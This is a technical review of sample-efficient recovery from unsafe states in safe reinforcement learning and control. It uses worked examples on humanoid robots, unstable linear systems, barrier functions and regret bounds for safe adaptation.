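# Sample-efficient recovery from unsafe states in safe reinforcement learning

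## What counts as recovery, and what counts as a trial?

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by acting on a system, observing the result and receiving a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints that the controller should respect, often while it is still learning. A controller that does not yet know its system well will sometimes violate these constraints, and outside disturbances will sometimes cause violations too. Recovery is the return to a set of states in which the system can safely remain. Recovery is sample-efficient if the controller needs few observations or attempts.

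In *ReLoco*, for example, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller for the 64.5-kilogram humanoid robot Tiangong 3.0 to walk, run and get up after a fall. The robot's state at any moment includes the tilt of its torso and the positions and speeds of its joints. The controller chooses an action, here a target position for each of 23 joints, and a fiftieth of a second later the robot is in a new state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. A safety constraint might require the torso to stay within a certain angle of the vertical, and a hard enough kick tips the torso past that angle.

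The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward for every step. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) adds safety through functions gᵢ of the state x, with gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 whenever constraint i holds. A sample is one observed transition (a state, an action and the next state).

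### Safe now, doomed later

The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the constraints now, including states where momentum makes a later violation unavoidable. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed, and the only constraint is that the distance must not fall below zero. A car 20 metres away at 20 metres per second satisfies this constraint. But if its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a collision is already certain. Similarly, the simulated pendulum in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) is balanced by a motor of limited strength and "necessarily falls down beyond a certain angle".

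An invariant set is one that the system never leaves under a given controller. For the car under full braking, one such set contains the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the remaining distance. The safe set to which a controller must return is usually invariant too, because a system that merely satisfies the constraint may violate it again an instant later. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) demonstrates this in an experiment that tracks progress with a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and grows as the system moves towards it. The system started outside the set, with a barrier value of −1.35. A naive controller with no safety margin brought it into the set after 0.707 seconds, but it left immediately, and after five seconds the value was −5.32. An adaptive controller with a margin brought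 it in after 0.528 seconds, within the calculated limit of 2.324 seconds, and kept it there.

A state is recoverable if the system can perform some sequence of actions that leads back to the safe set. A recovery policy is a rule for choosing those actions, and a backup controller is a recovery policy the designer supplies in advance. States that are not recoverable are called dead ends. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses the term for a patient's condition from which a bad outcome follows with probability one, regardless of later treatment.

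Much of the theory concerns a different boundary. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) works with the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever, and treats failure as absorbing, meaning that a system that fails stays failed. Under that convention, recovery from a violation is impossible by definition. This is reasonable for a car that has hit a wall, but not for a humanoid, which cannot avoid falling once it tilts too far but can get up afterwards. Being unable to avoid a violation is therefore different from being unable to recover from one, and the two coincide only where failure is permanent.

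Papers use "recoverable" and "recovery" both for systems that still satisfy their safety constraints and for systems that have already violated them. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) call a car's state recoverable if the car has not yet crashed and would eventually crash under its present policy, but a corrected policy can still bring it back to safety. They exclude states already in violation. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) likewise requires a backup controller to reach its inner safe region without leaving the constraint set. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) certify that a robot can hand control to a trusted recovery mode, also only from states that satisfy the constraints. By contrast, *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with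 Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) starts the system outside the safe set and requires it to return by a specified time.

A preventive safety guarantee does not cover a system that starts in violation. Its proof relies on a region where some controller already works, and such a system starts outside that region. Learning signals can also favor prevention over recovery. Hao and colleagues observe that their signal weakens as a violation grows, so it is most informative for avoiding violations and least informative for recovering from them.

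### Three answers to "how many trials?"

A trial is one run from a starting state until the agent returns to a safe state, fails or runs out of time. The experimenter chooses the time limit. Fu and colleagues count a get-up as successful if the torso rises above 1.0 metre and comes to within about 37 degrees of vertical in under five seconds, then stays there for another half second. In training, *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) allows a fallen robot three seconds before ending the attempt, so a robot that needs four seconds would fail there but pass Fu and colleagues' test.

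Even with the rule fixed, "how many trials does recovery take?" can refer to three quantities, and the Tiangong robot supplies a value for each:

| Quantity | What it measures | Tiangong 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return time | Time steps in one successful return | 2.64 seconds on average, or about 132 control steps |
| Learning cost | Samples or trials spent learning to return | About 1.97 billion simulated steps in a training run |
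| Test runs | Trials of the finished controller | 47 kicks to the standing robot |

Learning to recover took some fifteen million times as many steps as the recovery itself. At a fiftieth of a second per step, that is about fifteen months of simulated motion, which was feasible because Fu and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. None of the training took place on the physical robot. Saying that a robot "learns to recover in 132 steps" when it "recovers in 132 steps" would understate the training by the same factor of fifteen million.

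Average return times can mislead, because a trial that never ends in a return has no return time. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) averages over successful trials and counts failures separately, because time alone can favour policies that trade stability for speed. For example, in comparisons by Fu and colleagues, a controller trained to follow one prescribed get-up motion always succeeded from familiar poses, taking 3.84 seconds on average. From randomised fallen poses, its average time fell to 2.93 seconds, but its success rate dropped to 49.7%.

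Test runs have a similar problem with the denominator. Of the 47 kicks to the Tiangong robot, five did not knock it down and eight triggered a hardware protection stop. The robot got up after all of the remaining 34. Its recovery rate is therefore 100% if protection stops are excluded, or 81% (34 of 42) if they count as failures. The starting states matter at least as much. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) taught a smaller humanoid to get out from under furniture and other obstacles. It succeeded in 98.6% of simulated trials beneath loose plates, and in 95 of 150 attempts (63%) in real scenes.

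### Reading a guarantee with ε and δ

Theorems about how many samples a learner needs usually have this form: after n samples, the learner's error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The error ε is in the units of the quantity being estimated. The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that unrepresentative data lead to an error above ε. Sample complexity is the n needed for a given ε and δ. An upper bound on it is a number of samples that is enough, and a lower bound is a number that every method needs at least.

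Berkenkamp and colleagues proved a guarantee of this form. Their learner begins with a policy that already works close to the balance point. It models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and uses new measurements to enlarge the region from which its policy is certain to return to balance. A Lyapunov function v, which must fall at every step on the way to the goal, serves as the test. The number of measurements needed is the smallest n for which

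n / (βₙ² γₙ) ≥ C q (R + 1) / (L² ε²).

ε is the remaining uncertainty about the value of v one step ahead, and q is the number of state dimensions. R is the number of state-action pairs on a grid that a perfectly informed learner could certify. L bounds how steeply v changes, C depends on the measurement noise, and γₙ measures how much n measurements can reveal about the unknown dynamics. The failure probability δ appears only in βₙ, the width of the confidence intervals, which contains the square root of γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ).

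Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, so n grows roughly fourfold or more. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only 2.3 under a square root. In bounds of this type, greater accuracy therefore requires many more extra samples than greater confidence. The grid increases the requirement even more, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the system starts inside a region with a working policy and guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, it never leaves that region, so the result does not cover recovery from a start outside the safe set. For the simulated pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed βₙ at 2 instead of using the constants in the proof, because the theoretical intervals were too cautious. They reported a much larger safe region after 50 measurements, but the theorem does not imply that 50 are enough.

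*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses δ in a second sense, defining a state as viable if some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability 1 − δ. This δ is a risk in every run, however much the learner knows, whereas the δ in a sample bound applies once, to the whole dataset. For example, "We are 99% confident that the robot gets up nine times in ten" combines a 1% chance that we drew the wrong conclusion from the data with a 10% chance that the robot stays down after any given fall.

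### What the learner may do, and what its data must contain

Sample counts are comparable only between learners with the same kind of access to the system. A reset is outside help that puts the system back in a chosen or safe state. In simulation, a reset takes no effort. Fu and colleagues used resets to start half of their simulated robots somewhere along a get-up motion, from lying flat to nearly upright. With a physical robot, somebody has to lift the machine. A learner that gets a reset after every failure can fail thousands of times, while one without resets may have only one attempt.

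A generative model is a stronger form of help. This simulator returns a sample for any state and action the learner asks about, including states the learner could not reach by itself or could not leave. The learner can therefore study a dead end without entering it.

Some learners cannot choose their data and must learn from a fixed record. Coverage then matters most, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that the recovery policy will meet. For example, ten thousand hours of flawless walking contain no samples of a robot on its back. Guan and Li describe the same gap in driving, where disturbances push a car into states for which the data are sparse and include too few recovery actions.

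Persistent excitation is the condition that the inputs vary enough for the data to determine the system's dynamics. Suppose the next state is ax + bu, where x is the state, u the input, and a and b are unknown numbers. If the controller always applies u = −kx for a fixed k, the next state is (a − bk)x. The data then determine only a − bk, however long the run, because infinitely many pairs of a and b give the same value. Small random changes to the input would make it possible to estimate a and b separately, but they would also disturb a system that may already be in an unsafe state.

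### When a policy recovers and the robot does not

Much of safe reinforcement learning applies "recovery" to policies rather than states. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total cost stays below a limit. A policy recovers when it returns to the acceptable region after leaving it.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) aims to speed up that return. Standard methods multiply the cost by a weight that rises while the policy is over its limit. The weight takes time to build up and then overshoots, so the policy swings back and forth across the limit. CSPO adds an immediate correction during violations. This correction grows with the size of the violation, but takes smaller steps where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy's parameters.

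Their measure of success, time to safety, is the number of training epochs between the start of a violation and the first epoch whose average cost is back within the limit. On PointGoal, a simulated task in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazardous areas, CSPO averaged 3.1 epochs, while PPO-Lag, a standard method of the rising-weight type, averaged 7.1. One epoch is 20,000 steps, so these averages are about 62,000 and 142,000 steps. On the HalfCheetah running task, however, CSPO took 8.2 epochs, while a rival method, APPO, took 3.2.

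Time to safety measures how quickly training corrects a policy's average behaviour. It doesn't specify a starting state from which the robot must return, so none of these figures describes a robot leaving a hazard. The tasks limited cost to an average of 25 per episode, so a robot could enter hazardous areas in every episode of a "safe" epoch, and a given run in an epoch over the limit need not end in danger. From here on, recovery means a return from an unsafe physical state to a safe one.

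## How much can a controller learn before return becomes impossible?

A controller outside its safe set has to learn while the system keeps moving. If deviations grow by themselves, each step spent learning brings the system closer to a state from which no controller could bring it back. A system with one state and one input illustrates how little time this can leave. Let the next state be

x′ = 1.2x + u,

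where the input u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Without any input, the state grows by 20% per step. At x = 2.5 that growth adds 0.5, which is exactly as much as the strongest input can remove. States with |x| below 2.5 are therefore recoverable, and all others are dead ends.

The gap to 2.5 determines how long a return takes. Under the full correct input, u = −0.5 for positive x, the new gap is 2.5 − (1.2x − 0.5) = 1.2(2.5 − x), so the gap also grows by 20% per step. The system is back in the safe set once the gap reaches 1.5. From x = 1.5, the gap grows from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, so the return takes three steps. From a state just below 2.5, the gap starts near zero and takes many steps to reach 1.5.

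Now suppose the controller knows all of this except which way its input pushes. The system is x′ = 1.2x + bu, and b may be +1 or −1. Starting from x = 1.5, its first moves have these consequences if it acts correctly afterwards:

| First moves from x = 1.5 | State reached | Further steps to return | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input, right direction | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| No input for one step | 1.8 | 5 | 6 |
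| No input for two steps | 2.16 | 9 | 11 |
| One full input, wrong direction | 2.3 | 12 | 13 |
| No input for three steps | 2.59 | Return impossible | – |
| Two full inputs, wrong direction | 3.26 | Return impossible | – |

One mistake adds ten steps to the return, and a second makes return impossible. The controller can observe passively for up to two steps and still return. Starting from x = 1, it could observe for up to five steps, but from x = 2.1 it could not return after even one.

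The controller can learn b only by applying an input, because with u = 0 the next state is the same for both values of b. If its measurements are exact, a tiny test is best. An input of 0.01 leads to 1.81 or 1.79, which reveals b, and the return takes six steps in total either way. A full-size test would lead to a return in three steps or thirteen, depending on luck. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that if safe one-step learning of a controlled linear system is possible, it needs no more measurements than the number of state dimensions plus the number of inputs, which is two here.

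Noise affects the choice of test because larger tests reveal more about the system but can also use up more of the remaining margin. Suppose each reading of the state has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A controller that guesses b from the next reading is wrong 48% of the time after a test of size 0.01, and only 0.6% of the time after a full-size test. But the full-size test may have pushed the state to 2.3, where the next input must be right.

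### Which systems have a deadline

For an input limit U and a growth factor a above 1, the point of no return is U/(a − 1). If U is 0.5, the point of no return is 2.5 for a growth factor of 1.2 and 5 for a growth factor of 1.1. For a growth factor of 1.5 it is 1, and no state outside the safe set is recoverable.

Stein (2003) argues in *Respect the Unstable* that if a linear system has a direction in which deviations grow, and the force available along that direction is limited, a large enough deviation outgrows any correction. The same holds if the limit is on how fast the input can change. One of Stein's examples is the X-29, an experimental aircraft. In some flight conditions, a deviation in its pitch grew as fast as e^(6t), with t in seconds, or by a factor of 1.2 about every 0.03 seconds. At that rate, the two steps of passive observation that still allow return would last 0.06 seconds.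 In simulations of an early X-29 controller, a slightly larger command made a stable response diverge because the control surfaces could not move any faster. Stein also cites media reports that attributed the 1989 crash of a prototype Gripen fighter to this kind of limit.

Control theorists call the set of states from which a return is possible the recoverable region or the null controllable region. Hu (2001) studies it for systems that, like the example, move in discrete steps. *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region* (Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi, 2004) defines it as the states from which some input drives the system to zero without breaking a constraint. If only the input is constrained, the region depends entirely on the part of the system that grows exponentially, and it is bounded in the directions of that growth. The definition then covers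 starts outside a safe set. If the state is constrained too, the definition excludes any start that already violates the state constraint.

A controller has no deadline for learning if the system's state does not grow exponentially on its own. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Stochastic Linear Systems with Input Constraints* (Siriya, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies x′ = ax + bu plus random disturbances, where the controller knows neither a nor b, nor even the sign of b. The paper assumes that a lies between −1 and 1. Its controller estimates a and b from past data, acts on the estimates and adds small random inputs to keep the data informative. The paper proves that the average squared state stays bounded forever, for any starting state and any positive input limit. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) extends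 the approach to several dimensions, again assuming that the system does not amplify its own state.

These guarantees hold for starts outside a safe set, but they bound the size of the state, not the time it takes to return. They depend on mistakes being easy to reverse. With a growth factor of 1 and the same input limit, a full input in the wrong direction takes the state from 1.5 to 2, and one correct input takes it back to 1.5. With a growth factor of 1.2, the same mistake takes the state to 2.3, and getting back to 1.5 takes nine correct inputs.

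One way for a controller to learn enough before return becomes impossible is to measure more often. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that starts strictly inside the safe set with a known barrier function but an unreliable model. Whenever the model is too uncertain to confirm that any input is safe, the controller tries the input that might plausibly raise the barrier function most, measures the result and updates the model. The paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, a finite number of measurements N is enough to confirm a safe input again before the system reaches the boundary, provided the measurements are frequent enough for N of them to fit into the time the system takes to get there. That time depends on the system's top speed and on how much correction the best input can provide.

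In simulations where the controller could take a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second, a car's cruise control no longer needed to explore after about 6 seconds, and a quadrotor after about 2. At lower measurement rates some runs failed, though fewer than with random test inputs. The theorem assumes that sensors measure the state's rate of change directly, with noise that does not depend on the sampling rate. If the controller had to calculate the rate of change from successive positions, shorter intervals would make each measurement noisier, and faster sampling would help less.

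### Evidence before commitment

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) examines systems in which informative actions use up the safety margin, so a controller can run out of margin rather than time. The controller's probability of any violation over T rounds must be at most η under every model that is plausible at the start. Regret is how much less reward it earns than an oracle, an equally safe controller that knows the true model.

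A controller commits when it takes the first action after which it could no longer stay safe if a particular alternative model were true. In the worked example, a violation means leaving the region |x| < 2.5. At x = 1.5, the controller can still return after even a full input, whichever value b has, so that input is not a commitment. At x = 2.16, the controller has to commit. An input of −0.5 takes the state to 2.09 if b = +1 and to 3.09 if b = −1, and every other input also takes the state out of the region under at least one of the two models. The next reading would reveal b, but only after the controller has chosen its input.

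Saligrama therefore counts only the information available before commitment. The unit is the nat. If the data provide D nats, they raise the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true model by D on average, and one nat corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 2.7. Let α be the probability of committing when the alternative is true, which safety requires to be small. Let p be the probability of never committing when commitment would in fact have been right. Then

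p ≥ ½e^(−D) − α.

This is because the controller decides whether to commit using data collected beforehand. If those data are similar under both models, its behavior will be too. Since it must rarely commit under the alternative, it will also rarely commit when it should. Regret is then at least pG, apart from a small correction for runs that violate safety. Here G is the part of the oracle's reward that a controller can earn only by committing.

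Saligrama's simplest example is a device with thermal headroom d, which starts at d₀ and must not fall below zero. In each round the controller chooses a command u between 0 and U and earns a reward of u. The command uses up θu² of the headroom, where θ is zero for a healthy device and positive for a worn one. The controller then sees θu plus noise with standard deviation σ. A healthy device can run at full command forever, but on a worn one the sum of the squared commands must not exceed d₀/θ.

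Each command provides θ²u²/(2σ²) nats towards telling the two devices apart. While the controller stays within the worn device's budget, the total evidence cannot exceed

(θ²/2σ²) × (d₀/θ) = θd₀/(2σ²),

however many rounds it plays. If the permitted violation probability is η = 1/T², the evidence required for commitment is about ln(1/η) = 2 ln T, which keeps growing with T.

With θ = 1, σ = 1, d₀ = 2 and U = 1, the cap is 1 nat, but the requirement is 9.2 nats for 100 rounds and 13.8 for 1,000. Over 1,000 rounds, a healthy device could earn 1,000, while a controller that stays within the worn device's budget can earn at most √2000, or about 45. The inequality above implies an expected loss of at least 176. The exact form of Saligrama's theorem gives a much stronger bound at these values. A safe controller with a healthy device must stay within the worn device's budget at least 90% of the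 time, and it loses at least 864. A better estimation method cannot reduce this bound, because the evidence it would need is not available. Saligrama proves similar losses for a linear system in which the controller does not know which of two inputs drains its margin.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes another way for safe learning to stall. Data from a safe zone improve the model, and a better model enlarges the zone, until neither can improve the other. To get past that point, the learner needs a further assumption about how smoothly the system behaves. In the thermal example the limit is tighter, because the controller cannot collect unlimited data inside the zone.

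Either of two small changes to the device removes the obstacle. If the device regains 0.1 units of headroom per round, the cap becomes 1 + 0.05T nats, and the 13.8 nats needed for a 1,000-round run are available after about 256 rounds. The other change is a sensor that reads the remaining headroom directly, with the same noise. If the controller uses half the headroom on tests, the healthy and worn devices then differ by one unit for as long as it waits. Each further reading adds half a nat without any new command, and 28 readings are enough. Waiting uses no headroom because an idle device stays where it is. In the worked example, the controller can also read the state directly, but an idle system keeps moving towards the point of no return.

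Another of Saligrama's examples does include such a drift. One of eight components is deteriorating towards its limit, and the controller has 36 rounds to find out which, inspecting one component per round. It may exclude a component only if the chance of having excluded the wrong one stays below one in a million, which takes 13.8 nats. Inspecting a sound component provides about 3.1 nats on average. The controller identified the deteriorating component outright in only 10.6% of 100,000 simulated runs. At the deadline it still had 3.6 candidates on average, and it divided its countermeasures among them. This was safe and earned a reward of 0.39 per round, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protects all eight components and 1 for a controller with full knowledge. A controller that runs out of time can thus still benefit from partial knowledge, provided that one response works for all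 the remaining possibilities.

### Safe tests that can be repeated

Saligrama also proves a positive result, which requires a test that is safe under every plausible model, provides information each time and ends in a common state from which the controller can safely run the next test. The unknown quantity must be a single fixed number, and the controller must know whether a high or low estimate is more cautious. The reward lost to excess caution must also shrink as the estimate improves.

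Braking in front of a wall meets these conditions. In each episode, a vehicle starts at distance D from the wall, and the controller chooses its initial speed v, which is also the reward. The vehicle then brakes as hard as it can. Its deceleration θ is unknown but lies within a known range. It stops after a distance of v²/(2θ), so the fastest safe speed is √(2Dθ). Hard braking keeps the vehicle safe and also gives the controller a noisy measurement of θ. From this measurement, the controller calculates a lower confidence limit for θ and sets the next speed accordingly.

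In Saligrama's simulation, D = 1, the true θ is 1, the known range is 0.5 to 1.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability of any collision in 5,000 episodes must not exceed 1 in 25 million. The controller starts at speed 1.0, and the fastest safe speed is 1.41. If its estimates are close to the true value, the confidence formula keeps it at 1.0 for about the first 15 episodes, then allows roughly 1.27 after 100 episodes and 1.37 after 1,000. Total regret over T episodes grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average loss per episode tends to zero. A controller that never learned would lose 0.41 in every episode.

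The controller needs a safety margin around its estimate. If it treated its average measurement as exact, it would choose too high a speed half of the time. More data would make the excess smaller but no less likely. After ten such choices, the probability of at least one collision would be 82%.

### From lost reward to recovery

Saligrama's theorem is about regret under a safety guarantee. It does not cover how long a system takes to return after a violation, and the examples begin with the safety margin intact. The positive result is even less relevant to recovery, because in the braking example a reset returns the vehicle to its starting point after every episode. Saligrama leaves open the problem of systems that have no common state to return to.

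The inequality between p, α and D also applies to recovery, because it requires only two possible models and a decision made before the next reading, but the consequences are more severe. The controller of the thermal device can always set the command to zero and accept a lower reward. When an unstable system is outside its safe set, waiting also eventually makes return impossible. Both p and α are then probabilities of never returning, and their sum is at least ½e^(−D). To keep each of them at or below 1%, the controller needs D to be at least ln 25, or about 3.2 nats, before the decisive input.

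In the worked example, with x = 1.5 and a reading error of 0.2, a test input of size s provides 50s² nats, so the inequality requires a test of at least 0.25. This is necessary but not sufficient, because guessing b from the next reading with at most a 1% chance of error requires a test of 0.47, just within the controller's limit of 0.5. If the test pushes the state the wrong way, the return takes 12 steps in total. With a reading error of 0.25, even a full-size test would leave a 2.3% chance of a wrong guess, and if that test pushed the state the wrong way, there would be no time for another.

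## How few measurements suffice when part of the system is known?

In the example x′ = 1.2x + bu, most of the danger came from not knowing which way the input pushes the state. A controller that knows this and can measure how far the system is from safety may need very little data. In an idealised setting, the current state, the current velocity and the last input are enough.

A barrier function φ can serve as the measure. Suppose the controller makes φ rise at a rate of at least η at every moment until φ reaches a threshold θ. A system that starts at x₀ then gets there within a time of

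(θ − φ(x₀)) / η.

The numerator is the initial shortfall. If φ starts at −0.4, the threshold is 0.1, and φ rises by at least 0.5 per time unit, the return takes at most 1 time unit. A threshold above zero puts the system slightly inside the safe set instead of on its edge.

The usual barrier condition is weaker. It lets φ fall, but no faster than in proportion to its own value. This keeps a system that starts inside from ever crossing zero. For a system that starts outside, it makes the shortfall shrink by a fixed fraction per time unit, so the system approaches the safe set but may never reach it. (Some variants, such as the one that Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, propose, allow the system to leave a set as long as it comes back.)

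### What a single instant cannot reveal

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) studies systems whose velocity is f(x) + g(x)u. The drift f is the motion the system would have without any input, and the input matrix g determines how the inputs u affect the state. The controller has no information about f except that it is continuous and finite, and has only partial information about g.

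Their first theorem concerns a controller that sees only the current state. Place the system on the boundary of the safe set, where φ = 0, and let the controller choose any input u. For that choice there is a drift that defeats it, namely

f(x₀) = −∇φ(x₀) − g(x₀)u,

where the gradient ∇φ is the direction in which φ rises most steeply. The velocity is then −∇φ, so φ falls and the system leaves the safe set at once. The controller cannot rule this drift out, because it has no information about f. Knowing g exactly would not help.

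This result concerns leaving the safe set, not returning to it, and its proof requires a start exactly on the boundary. *Approximation-Free Control Barrier Functions for Prescribed-Time Reach-Avoid of Unknown Systems* (Sawarkar and Jagtap, 2025) presents a controller that also reacts only to the current state and requires neither f nor the exact g, yet keeps the system inside a moving ball that avoids all obstacles. The input is proportional to ln((1 + e)/(1 − e)), where e is the distance from the centre of the ball as a fraction of its radius. This factor is 1.1 halfway out, 2.9 at nine tenths of the radius and 5.3 at 99%, and it has no upper limit, so the input can offset any bounded drift before the state reaches the edge. The method needs unlimited input and a ball that initially lies entirely in the safe region, so it does not cover a start outside the safe set.

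### The last velocity already contains the drift

A controller that also remembers the immediate past, however briefly, can do more. In the algorithm of Ray and colleagues, an ordinary controller, which may be a half-trained learner, chooses the input as long as φ is above θ. Once φ is at or below θ, a correction replaces that input. An instant earlier the velocity was

v = f(x) + g(x)u_last.

If the controller now changes its input by Δu, the velocity becomes v + g(x)Δu. The controller can measure v, which includes the unknown drift f, so it never has to estimate f.

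As an example, a one-state system has φ = 1 − x, so its safe set is x ≤ 1. The system is at x = 1.4, its last input was 0, and it is moving away from the safe set at a measured velocity of 0.8. The gain g is between 0.5 and 2. For φ to rise at a rate of at least η = 0.5, the velocity must fall from 0.8 to −0.5 or below, so gΔu must be −1.3 or below. At the least favourable gain, 0.5, the input must change by −2.6. With θ = 0.1, the shortfall θ − φ is 0.5, so the return takes at most 1 time unit if the controller keeps making such corrections.

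If the gain is actually 2, the same correction produces a velocity of −4.4, and φ rises 3.9 faster than necessary. The controller can then reduce the correction, but the largest possible gain is now the worst case, so it can raise its input by at most 3.9/2 = 1.95. This brings the velocity to −0.5.

With several states, g is a matrix, and one input may push several states at once. The algorithm uses the singular value decomposition to split g into separate channels, each with an input direction, a state direction and a strength. The directions must be known exactly, and each strength to within fixed factors. The controller divides the required rise in φ among the channels and calculates each push for the least favourable strength, as in the example.

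The published formula obtains the push by multiplying the measured velocity by a matrix, so it has no solution when the velocity is exactly zero, as when the system is at rest outside the safe set. Choosing the push directly avoids this problem. For a system at rest at x = 1.4, an input change of −1 would be enough.

To prove that the system returns, Ray and colleagues first show that φ rises at a rate of at least η whenever it is at or below θ, for every strength within the known bounds. Dividing the initial shortfall by η gives the time limit. To show that φ then stays at or above θ, they extend Nagumo's theorem of 1942, which says roughly that a system cannot leave a set if its velocity never points outwards at the boundary. The input and velocity jump when the correction takes over, so the extension uses only the rate of change just after each moment. To drop below θ, φ would have to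 stop rising at some moment while below θ, which the first part of the proof rules out.

The theorem covers starts outside the safe set, and its guarantee has no failure probability δ. "Sample-optimal" refers to the history used for each decision, which is the last input and two neighbouring readings of the state, whatever the number of dimensions. Learning a model of the system typically takes at least as many samples as there are dimensions. The controller needs no earlier trials or resets, but it must keep measuring throughout the return because the drift changes as the state moves. With a reading every hundredth of a time unit, the return in the example could involve 100 readings.

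### How much the guarantee assumes

The theorem places no limit on the input. Suppose the actuator in the example can supply at most 1.5 in either direction. The table compares the unlimited and limited cases for three possible gains, with return times calculated at constant velocity.

| True gain | Velocity with input −2.6 | Return time | Velocity with input −1.5 | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
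| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | +0.05 | No return |
| 1 | −1.8 | 0.28 | −0.7 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −4.4 | 0.11 | −2.2 | 0.23 |

At a gain of 0.5, the system keeps moving away even under the strongest input, so choosing a smaller η does not restore the guarantee. The controller could calculate its gain from the next velocity reading, but it would have no stronger input to use. A guaranteed return requires an input limit above 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. With a limit of 2, the guaranteed rate is 0.2 and the return takes up to 2.5 time units, provided the drift does not get stronger on the way.

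Ray and colleagues suggest choosing θ and η so that a correction is still enough in practice when the actuator's limit cuts it off. A larger θ starts the correction earlier for a system about to leave the safe set, but it doesn't help one that is already outside.

The controller also needs to know a barrier function whose gradient is non-zero everywhere outside the safe set, because it uses the gradient to choose which way to push. The function φ = 1 − (x² − 4)² does not meet this condition. It is positive in two separate regions, around x = 2 and x = −2. At x = 0 its value is −15 and its gradient is zero, so the formula gives no direction, although either direction would lead to safety. At x = 0.01 the gradient is non-zero, but so small that the system would have to move at a speed of about 3 to raise φ by 0.5 per time unit.

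A more restrictive condition is that the system must have as many independent inputs as states. The controller can then change every component of the velocity immediately, and if its inputs are also unlimited, dead ends do not arise. The car approaching an obstacle does not meet this condition. Braking changes its speed but does not immediately change the rate at which the distance shrinks, so no input can make a barrier function based on distance alone start rising at once. Ray and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with a bicycle, but it has two states and only one input, the steering angle, so it does not meet the condition either. The method could probably be adapted to the bicycle, because a larger steering input is enough wherever steering affects φ. In general, systems with fewer inputs than states need a sequence of inputs to produce the required change.

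Mistaking the direction of the input's effect is much worse than misjudging its strength. If the gain in the example is −0.5 instead of +0.5, the correction of −2.6 raises the velocity from 0.8 to 2.1, and the controller's next correction of −5.2 raises it to 4.7. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every linear system with one input and one output if the direction was unknown, and that Nussbaum disproved this. His solution tries both directions in turn. One suitable rule, given in *Funnel control* (2023), multiplies the error by k² cos k, where k keeps growing while the error persists. The multiplier is about −10 at k = π and +39 at k = 2π, so the controller eventually pushes hard enough in the right direction, and the error tends to zero. Before then, it may push hard in the wrong direction, and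 there is no guaranteed limit on how long recovery takes, so a system with a point of no return may pass it first.

### Noise, sampling and delay

When a controller calculates velocity from successive positions, the result is again noisier at shorter intervals. If each position has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, the velocity error has one of 0.14 at an interval of 0.01 time units. At an interval of 0.001 it is 1.4, which is more than the velocity of 0.8 in the example. At longer intervals, the measured velocity is out of date. The theorem avoids this trade-off by assuming exact measurements in continuous time, and Ray and colleagues leave noise and discrete time to future work.

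Flight control has long used the same idea of combining the last measured rate of change with a change in the input. *Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation* (Autenrieb and Shin, 2024) adds safety margins for sensor errors and for changes between readings. In the worked example, if the measured velocity could be wrong by up to 0.3, the input would have to change by −3.2 instead of −2.6, so noise increases the demand on the actuator.

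In one simulation, the drift was 60% of the value used in the controller, and the sensors had an oscillating error of up to 0.1. A standard barrier-function controller left the safe set, while the version with margins stayed inside but oscillated. Filtering the measurements made the motion smoother. In another simulation, of a hypersonic glider, the version with margins kept the pitch rate within 10 degrees per second although its aerodynamic data were off by 30%. The guarantee requires a known input matrix and known error bounds, and it covers only systems that start inside the safe set.

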